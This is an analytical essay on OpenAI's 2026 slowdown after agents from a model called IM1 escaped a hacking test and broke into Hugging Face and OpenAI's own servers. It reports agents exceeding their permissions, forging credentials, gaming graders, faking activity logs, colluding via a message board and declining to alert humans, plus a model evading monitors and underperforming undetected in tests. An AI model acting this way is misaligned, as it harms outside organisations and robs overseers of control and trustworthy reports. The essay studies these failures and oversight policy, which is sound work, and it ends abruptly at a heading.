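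If a model gives the correct tokens at three places in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and its score is their average, 0.77. A model that gave the correct token a probability of about 46 per cent every time would score the same. On OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, equivalent to 37 per cent, and GPT-4 about 0.91, or 40 per cent. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76, or 47 per cent, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

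METR looked for changes of pace in these data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of 13 models plotted by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The chart shows no slowing after the breach.

But the acceleration began five months before the pause, so nothing OpenAI decided in July can have caused it, and there are competing explanations for it. The LessWrong forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. On this account, a model code-named Spud combined two years of delayed improvements around March 2026, and later models benefited from computing power that had built up in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares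 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test data are limited and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. These objections, if right, weaken the evidence for an acceleration, but they are not evidence of a slowdown.

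The more basic problem is that the summer's pause was in RL, which Pachocki's chart does not measure. The chart shows the loss of the base model, which pretraining produces before RL begins. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on the RL stage. Pausing RL for two weeks, or even a year, would therefore not change any existing base model's score.

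The chart can miss large gains in capability. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. Because pretraining loss barely reflected three years of progress from RL, the chart could not be expected to show a two-week interruption to that work.

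Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how large the unmeasured part is, based on reasoning models with public weights. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the leading edge of such models overall (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to private models like OpenAI's. If it does, a long halt in RL could remove a large share of the company's progress without showing on the chart.

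Even a pause in pretraining would not have been visible on the chart if it had lasted only two weeks. At METR's faster rate of 0.156 a year, pretraining improves the loss by about 0.006 in two weeks. That is less than a hundredth of the scores on the chart, which covers only 13 models over four years. An RL pause could affect the chart only indirectly, by delaying a release. METR plots models by release date, so a model that OpenAI released two weeks late would appear two weeks further to the right, but nobody could recognise the shift without knowing the planned release date.

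Pachocki's proposal for common limits would restrain a different part of training from the one OpenAI restrained in the summer. Under the proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity, among other measurements, until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. A limit based mainly on perplexity would restrain pretraining but not RL, and Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that developers would then try to get more out of RL. In July and August OpenAI restrained RL and, as far as its posts show, left pretraining alone. Its GPU figures suggest that a similar substitution followed, as chips moved from Astra to other models.

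OpenAI's account of its September chart of RL compute goes no further than the week after 7 August. If the company published the data behind the chart through to December, with the dates of the two-week pause marked, outsiders could see how far RL compute fell in July, when it recovered, and whether a run large enough to be the postponed one ever began.

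## Whether switching off one model removes the danger

OpenAI shut down IM1, the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. This removed the cause of the attack only if the cause was specific to IM1. If OpenAI's training methods caused the attack, its next model could behave the same way. If the test caused it, any capable model that took the test could do the same.

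OpenAI does not claim that the shutdown was enough. In its technical report, it calls the breach "an outlier scenario" in which several things went wrong together. The test contained impossible tasks, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their instructions. OpenAI argues that it has acted on each of these problems by stopping the model that drove the attack, tightening the sandboxes, starting to monitor its tests and strengthening the training that teaches models how to behave.

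In RL, a program called a grader scores each attempt. OpenAI is making wider use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. OpenAI says these graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to keep to their original permissions during long tasks even when they find exposed passwords.

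OpenAI is also making changes earlier in training, adding pretraining material about unauthorised access and screening out AI-generated text that could teach bad behaviour. The screening matters because developers often train new models on the output of older ones. METR did not investigate whether IM1 had generated training data for OpenAI's products. If it had, some of its behaviour could persist in those products after it was switched off.

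OpenAI says that many of these methods were in development well before the breach and that it is now applying them more broadly.

### Calvin's objection

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued in a post on X in late July that OpenAI's statements about the shutdown might give false assurance. According to Nolan, he reasoned that reward hacking has much more to do with training methods than with any specific model. If he is right, OpenAI could destroy every copy of IM1 and still get a similar model by repeating the training.

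Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct flag and 0 for anything else, and the task is impossible. A model that stops and reports this always scores 0. A model that looks for a way to cheat, and finds one in 2 per cent of attempts, scores 0.02 on average. RL strengthens whatever behaviour scores higher, so over many thousands of attempts it makes cheating more common, whichever model it started with.

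A forum essay, *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, applies similar reasoning to persistence. If a training environment has no simulated user for the model to consult, the model can earn rewards only by sticking with the task. A model trained in many such environments could learn a general rule of never stopping, and could exploit ever smaller flaws in the grader as it became more capable.

Rewarding the model for stopping is the obvious fix, but it is hard to get right. If stopping always earned 0.3 points, the model would stop on impossible tasks, but it would also give up on a hard task it could solve one time in five, because trying would earn only 0.2 points on average. The reward has to depend on whether the task is impossible, and for many ExploitGym tasks nobody knew. OpenAI's plan to reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks should work best on tasks the company has already found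 to be broken.

Evidence from models other than IM1 supports Calvin's general point. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which researchers used RL to train models in flawed environments, then measured how well the models did the intended task and how often they cheated. Cheating arose spontaneously in almost every environment. In some, a model found an exploit by chance, received a reward and then used the exploit more and more. OpenAI found that during RL focused on capabilities, o3 and its newer models came to reason more about how they were being graded or overseen.

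The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also preoccupied with the scorer. METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the systems found that 97 had shown interest in the scorer or its source code. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

Given these findings, OpenAI's methods would likely produce some reward hacking in any model. But most reward hacking is minor, so the findings do not explain why IM1's agents went as far as breaking into another company.

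### What changed during IM1's training

OpenAI used what it learned from the breach to improve its AI monitors. It then used them to search the records of millions of past attempts, from both training and tests, for the kinds of behaviour seen in July. The monitors examined the models' written reasoning, actions and final output.

OpenAI reports that out-of-bounds probing increased during one training run that contributed to IM1. The probing mainly involved searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network and system settings, and testing the limits of the tools provided. In the same retrospective review, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

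OpenAI gives two examples of probing that earned a reward. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, using a tool that compared its output with the library's. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the library was stored, copied the original into its answer and received a high score. In the other, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular time on it, but the site had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time directly.

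These rewards fit Calvin's explanation well. A habit that came entirely from pretraining would have been present when RL began, with no particular reason to grow. But OpenAI describes only one run, with no comparison run in which it withheld the rewards. The model was also becoming more capable, which could have let it find more things to probe. OpenAI says only that reinforcement "may have contributed" to what IM1 did later.

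The company trains models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. It believes that some learned from this to collaborate even without the tool, which would explain the communication. In rare cases during training, one agent left a note on a shared system, often as a reminder to itself, and others realised they could use the system to exchange answers. Training then reinforced the behaviour.

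Part of this history was specific to IM1. OpenAI trained it while the improvised message board and the unintended route to the internet were open, so its agents could practise using them. Models trained on the repaired systems should not get the same practice. This is a good reason to think OpenAI's security work would have removed part of the cause even if its graders had stayed the same.

Agents posted the first message on the message board on 12 May, about a month before IM1's training began, so IM1 did not invent the board. The earlier agents may have come from a model that IM1 was later built on, since OpenAI refers to more than one run that contributed to IM1. But METR notes that similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, which had no connection to IM1, so shutting down one OpenAI model could not remove a tendency that other developers' models share.

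### Whether other models behaved the same way

GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest comparison, because its agents took the same test at the same time and could reach the same message board. METR searched for the records of agents that had used the main board and found 1,074 from IM1 and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. It also estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack and that 95 per cent of them came from IM1. Together, these figures give a rough idea of how readily each model joined.

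| | IM1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found to have used the board | 1,074 | 122 |
| Agents that joined the attack (estimate) | 665 | 35 |
| Share that joined | 62% | 29% |

On these figures, an IM1 agent that used the board was about twice as likely to join the attack as a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that used it. The gap is uncertain because METR's percentages are approximate. If GPT-5.6 Sol had supplied 7 per cent of the attackers instead of 5, about 40 per cent of its agents on the board would have joined. The two models' agents may also have had different amounts of time to work.

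IM1 therefore seems to have been worse, but it was not the only model willing to attack. The comparison cannot show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have started an attack by itself. IM1 agents re-established the board in July and did most of the work against Hugging Face, so most GPT-5.6 Sol agents that joined were following others.

The shutdown did not remove every model that had taken part in the breach. OpenAI withdrew IM1 completely but kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards, which was defensible if those safeguards worked.

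A third model was involved in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI describes it as an internal model from the same family as Astra, but with different post-training (the training after pretraining, including RL). In a separate test run, its agents found a stored signing key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging credentials, all of which earlier agents had left in the package server's cache. They used these to make themselves administrators of the server. OpenAI also says agents took administrator control of a group of research machines and created public entry points that potentially exposed some internal systems to the internet, and it appears to attribute these steps to the same run.

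This is compatible with OpenAI's statement of 28 July that no model "planned for upcoming release" took part in exploiting Hugging Face. The Astra relative attacked OpenAI, and the company did not intend to release that model. But the statement covered less than many readers would have wanted to know. Altman was in Washington that week to preview Astra, and a close relative of it had broken into OpenAI's systems nine days before the statement.

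OpenAI mentions this model's different post-training to distance it from the Astra models planned for release, and says that post-training shapes much of a model's behaviour. If so, the episode is also evidence against blaming IM1 alone, because this model, with its different post-training, also attacked systems outside its task. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the earlier agents had done the hardest work, and using a stolen key takes less skill and initiative than stealing it.

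The episode also shows that an attack can leave behind tools that still work after the model that made them is deactivated. Deactivating IM1 would not have stopped another model from using that key. OpenAI dealt with this separately by removing the agents' accounts and footholds and rebuilding the affected systems.

The summer's trouble also occurred outside hacking tests. The model that left its sandbox and posted to GitHub was in limited use inside the company and failed in ways OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes the added risk to persistence, which gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI had trained IM1 for persistence too.

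### How much the test contributed

The best evidence against the test is that the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

Impossible tasks may have been even more common. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's designers that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, or 269 to 359, cannot be solved as intended. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's models had produced correct flags for at least 71 impossible tasks, presumably through shortcuts that OpenAI's version of the test did not check for. The estimate could also be too high.

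OpenAI also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy. It found that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the board. Both findings identify conditions that set off the behaviour, but they do not show that those conditions were sufficient, because an agent facing an impossible task can stop, and some agents refused to join in.

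Many of the agents knew that the attack was outside their task, so they had not misunderstood the test. METR searched about 1,300 records for agents that considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing. It found between three and six that considered it, and none of them did.

In experiments it calls preliminary, OpenAI found that a model's rate of attacking infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under production settings. The experiments compared the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, with the shorter, more generic instructions OpenAI uses to test research models. The Codex instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

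The model's weights were the same in both settings, so the experiment shows that the weights alone do not determine whether it attacks. OpenAI changed both the instructions and the software, so the experiment cannot show which made the difference. It also does not show how the model would behave without those instructions or that software, which is how researchers often run it and how a thief probably would.

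A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. It would have cut the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to about seven. Seven agents might never have built a busy message board, and without one the attack might have failed. But one agent found the 14 exposed credentials, and another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, so a small number could still do serious damage.

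The evidence suggests that the danger came from a combination of training and testing. Training gave several models a tendency to persist, cheat and cooperate without permission. The test then gave them impossible tasks, a great deal of time and a way out. IM1 had the tendency more strongly than GPT-5.6 Sol, so shutting it down reduced the danger, but Calvin was right that the shutdown left the main source of the tendency in place. OpenAI's better answer to him is the change in training, which can be judged by how later models behave.

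### How later models behaved

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

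That improvement is modest compared with the hundredfold effect of changing the instructions and software. It was also measured against GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary coding work, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would compare with IM1 on impossible hacking tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only 45 days after linking its agents to the breach, which left little time for new training methods to take effect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company restarted a large frontier RL run on 28 August, apparently the one it had described as on hold two days earlier. GPT-6 Astra came out six days after the restart.

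OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra had better control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. If the flags in the coding simulation depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour being harder to see. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because OpenAI also found fewer violations in its other tests.

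On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The week before, the company had again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation.

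Two months after OpenAI shut down IM1, a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, showed a similar combination of persistence and unauthorised behaviour. This is the strongest evidence for Calvin's objection since he made it. However, GPT-6.1 Astra might have behaved worse without the new training, and the decision to withhold the model is evidence that OpenAI's release checks worked.

However, release checks would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never intended to release IM1 and the damage happened during testing. For models not meant for release, protection has to come from training, sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI has since introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra models must pass before its staff can use them, which provides some of the protection that release checks do not.

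Monitoring also has weaknesses. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do. The company also found no evidence that the model was hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text. Still, the results are a reason not to rely heavily on monitoring to remedy faults in training.

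### What would settle the matter

Comparing later releases cannot isolate the effect of the new training, because each model also differs from the last in size, data and ability. A better experiment would train two copies of one base model, one with the methods used for IM1 and one with the new graders and environments. OpenAI could then run both copies and IM1 on the unsolved ExploitGym tasks in a sealed environment with a decoy package server and a decoy outside company. All three would need the same instructions and amount of time.

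| Models that attack the decoy company | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| IM1 only | The fault was largely peculiar to IM1, and the shutdown removed it |
| IM1 and the copy trained the old way | Calvin was right about the cause, and the new training works |
| All three | The new training is not enough, and safety depends on containment |

Repeating the experiment with tasks known to be solvable, and again with the production instructions, would show how much of the behaviour came from the way the test was set up. OpenAI already has an evaluation it could start from. Publishing the results separately for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra would be an easy first step, although it would not separate the effects of training methods from those of other differences between the models.

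The experiment would have to be large. If a model makes 3,000 independent attempts without attacking anything, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 0.1 per cent (3 divided by 3,000, by a standard statistical rule). At that rate, a test with 30,000 agents could still produce 30 attackers. July's agents also did not act independently. After one read a file from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others joined in, so testers would have to run agents in large groups as well as alone.

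Models might also recognise the test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reported in 2025 that special training had cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but warned that the models' growing ability to tell when they were being evaluated might have affected the result. A model that left the decoy alone might likewise have done so because it recognised the test. Testers could reduce this doubt by building the decoy from realistic systems and checking whether the model behaves the same way in monitored everyday work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

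## Whether the slowdown was required, voluntary or convenient

Long before the breach, OpenAI had published a policy on when it would stop developing a model. If the policy covered the models that broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had already promised to slow down. Otherwise, the company slowed down by choice, or because it could not safely use its research systems until it repaired them.

### The rule OpenAI wrote for itself

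The policy in force in July 2026 was the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

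Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can plan "novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets and carry them out from end to end. A hardened system is one whose owners have taken steps to make it difficult to attack.

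If a model is Critical, OpenAI's guideline is to "halt further development" until the company has specified what safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had described only those for a High standard. Once it specifies them for Critical, development can continue if the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI does not define "further development", which could mean work on that model alone or on its successors too.

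OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

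*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog commentary on this version, concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that safeguards work. The commentary also said the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high.

### Whether the breach was already Critical

In late July, several unnamed AI safety experts told Fortune that the attack on Hugging Face might already have crossed the Critical threshold. If it had, OpenAI was committed to pausing.

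Their argument is strongest on the second route to Critical. OpenAI had asked its agents to solve test tasks. Without being told to attack a company, the agents chose a target, found unknown flaws in two organisations' software and gained administrator control. This was an end-to-end attack from a general goal, and arguably a novel one, since OpenAI gives the use of new, unknown flaws as an example of a novel operation.

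The word "hardened" is difficult to apply because OpenAI does not define it. The High threshold already includes automated end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets", so Critical presumably requires tougher targets. Hugging Face had a security team and looked after other companies' private code. But the agents got in partly by using credentials that users had left in a public dataset, and their outside base was an application that a Modal customer had left open without a password. A commercial web service with exposed credentials fits the High description better than the Critical one.

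OpenAI had also foreseen this kind of escape and listed it under High, warning that models able to bypass its sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its ability to track every other risk. The experts' reading is defensible, but the wording makes it less plausible.

The case against OpenAI is stronger under the High threshold. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI can meet this requirement by showing, for example, that monitoring reliably catches harmful actions or that the surrounding system makes them impossible. In July it ran tens of thousands of agents without monitoring, in a sandbox they could escape. OpenAI could reply that a test is not a deployment, and the framework leaves this unclear. But if a test on that scale counts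 as deployment, OpenAI broke this requirement whether or not any model was Critical.

### The finding about Astra, and the missing one about IM1

By 30 July OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied that the models in the breach were Critical. In August a spokesperson repeated that the company was reviewing the breach with external advisers and would publish its findings, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

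On 7 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It added that Astra had not taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the threshold assessment was preliminary and not a formal classification.

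OpenAI formally classified Astra on 1 September, calling it "the first model we are designating at this level". Working with human experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it had combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

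OpenAI had not designated IM1 as Critical, and it does not appear to have published any level for the model. On 7 August it wrote that it had assessed "previous models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Those models may or may not include IM1. OpenAI may have assessed IM1 without publishing the result, since it promises to publish results only for major deployments.

The framework may not have covered IM1. It applies to models OpenAI plans to release, and OpenAI did not plan to release IM1. It also applies to agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. There is a good case that IM1 met that condition, because OpenAI had described it as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. When coverage is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group decides, and OpenAI has not reported any decision about IM1.

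The question became less pressing on 25 July, when OpenAI stopped all training and use of IM1 and its derivatives. A halt could not have required more for that model. A Critical rating would still have mattered for OpenAI's other work, because the company would have had to explain why it could safely develop models of similar ability.

The framework therefore accounts for some parts of the slowdown much better than others.

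| Step | Whether the framework required it |
|---|---|
| Shutdown of IM1, 25 July | Only if IM1 was Critical or heading there, which OpenAI has never stated |
| Two-week RL pause, beginning in late July | Only if OpenAI already expected the models in training to become Critical |
| Restrictions on Astra, 7 August | Probably, since the rule also covers models "forecasted to reach" Critical |
| Hold on the largest RL run, until 28 August | Probably, from 7 August, since OpenAI later wrote that its larger delayed runs were for future versions of Astra |

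Even in August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that failed its new security requirements. That complied with the framework if those requirements were the missing Critical standard, but in that case OpenAI began working under the standard almost as soon as it had written it. Under a stricter reading, the company should have stopped everything until it had published a complete standard.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not appear to have published a new version before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

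### Whether California's law forced OpenAI's hand

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives companies' own safety policies legal force by requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

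State officials did not treat the breach as reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the governor's emergency services office, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explained in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the law might not require a report. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They thought the higher risk would be the hardest condition to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

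At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that some had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception easier to establish but does not affect the last condition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further than Arnold and Llerena, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion may not apply, however, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

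SB 53 also required OpenAI to follow its published framework. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had violated this requirement with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the claim, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. But Bonta does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the claim that SB 53 would support.

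Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified.

In August a coalition of states that included Alabama sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it stop the testing that had led to the breach. The letter was not a court order, and OpenAI had already stopped much of this work in July. Legal pressure may have made the company slower to resume, but there is no sign that any authority ordered it to slow down.

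### Caution, or repairs it could not avoid

Altman presents the slowdown as a choice made for safety. When OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, he wrote on X that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. He also told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports.

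Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also saw the pause as a good sign. She takes pacing to mean that developers give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, by choice or because they have to, rather than a delay of fixed length. On that view, it matters little whether a rule required the pause, as long as the company met the standard before resuming.

The timing gives Altman some support. The RL pause began before the finding about Astra, when OpenAI had not publicly rated any model Critical, and it affected models that had not attacked anyone. But agents had just taken control of some of OpenAI's research machines, and any company would take compromised systems offline to repair them. Much of the July stoppage would probably have happened even if OpenAI's leaders had cared only about protecting the company's property.

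The hold on the largest RL run is better evidence of caution, because repairs alone would not have required it. By 18 August OpenAI could train models again, but it wanted its smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment" before it started the largest one.

Alan Chan, a research fellow at the AI policy institute GovAI, thought the slowdown broadly fitted the Preparedness Framework, whose logic is to continue only once safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Axios described the August restrictions on Astra as required by the framework. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had acted "voluntarily", but was referring to its decision to inform the government.

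OpenAI could have been both cautious and compliant in slowing down, since it wrote the framework itself and its chief executive could have overruled the Safety Advisory Group. He could defend the slowdown to investors and staff by citing the framework.

Keeping staff may have been a separate reason for the pause. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort and argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without one. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Axios does not say why they left, so the departures show only that OpenAI had reason to worry about losing more people.

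### Whether the pause could withstand competition

Other researchers doubted that a voluntary slowdown would last. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that slowing down worsens a company's position in the race and that outsiders can rarely tell whether a slowdown is sincere. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, argued that if OpenAI kept slowing while others did not, it would be "replaced by Anthropic", so any pause had to cover the whole industry. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that pacing provides time but not safety.

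OpenAI had strong reasons to hurry. It was preparing for an expected stock market listing, and eWeek cites estimates that it would spend $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years, against annual revenue of about $20 billion. The framework's exception for less careful rivals would also have let the company lower its safeguards openly, though OpenAI has not announced using it.

The restart on 28 August gives critics some support. It came ten days after OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment, and ten days is a short time to learn how a model behaves.

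But OpenAI did have some evidence from a test it published on 1 September. The test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave models the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never tried. The result is encouraging for the version of Astra tested, but the delayed run was for later versions.

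Adam Gleave, chief executive of the research organisation FAR.AI, thought OpenAI's new measures, if implemented well, would probably stop the current generation of agents from causing harm. He was less sure about more capable ones. Events in September supported both parts of this view, since OpenAI's agents again exceeded their instructions, and the company again paused training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had slowed down more than once despite commercial pressure, but it had also resumed in August before solving the problem.

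### Whether the pause was a cover for financial trouble

A more cynical theory is that OpenAI was struggling financially and used safety as an excuse. No named analyst, investor or official appears to have argued this. Anonymous commenters on an online forum suggested it in August, reasoning that investors forgive a shortfall caused by caution more readily than one caused by incompetence, because caution may be temporary. One commenter said they were explaining how the theory would work, not endorsing it.

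There is no direct evidence that OpenAI slowed down because it was financially convenient, and the timing fits that explanation poorly. The slowdown began on about 20 July, so OpenAI could not use it to excuse weak results for the quarter that ended in June. OpenAI's revenue comes from models it has already released, and customers could use those throughout. The August restrictions did not save much money either, since the company moved most of the affected chips to other models. The financial pressures that eWeek describes were a reason to release new models quickly, and a pause delayed them.

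The announcement may still have been convenient. By 18 August OpenAI was facing letters from members of Congress and state officials, and a story about slowing down for safety made it look better than one about failing to notice its own agents. That could help explain how the company described the pause, but it is weak evidence about why the pause began. A company that paused for publicity would probably have announced it prominently right away. In July, Altman only mentioned the pause on a podcast, giving security as the reason, and OpenAI published no detailed account until 18 August.

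### The argument that slowing down was a mistake

A company that slows down while its rivals keep going may hand the lead to less careful developers. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. In the revised policy, which Axios quotes, Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

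KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. In August, days before OpenAI gave details of its slowdown, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in the report.

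Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a Wall Street Journal column in late July that the benefits of distributing AI widely outweigh the risks "by quite a margin". He said the United States should put its effort into computing power, talent and better models of its own, not new restrictions. He was writing about national policy, before OpenAI had published any details of its pause, but his reasoning would also apply to the pause, because a company that stops training delays whatever benefits its next model would bring.

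President Trump's position was less clear. On 29 July he told reporters that his administration was "looking at controls" on AI after the recent security incidents. He also said the United States must not restrict its companies so much that it would "come in second to China", which he said had virtually no controls. His warning was about government rules that might last for years, and he did not criticise OpenAI for slowing down.

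The competitive argument is weaker against a pause this short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after it linked the breach to its agents, and there is no evidence that a rival or a Chinese developer gained a lasting lead in the meantime. The argument is also about who will build the most powerful models, but the immediate danger in July came from OpenAI's own laboratory. Securing that laboratory made other companies safer from OpenAI's agents, regardless of what developers in China did.

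### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

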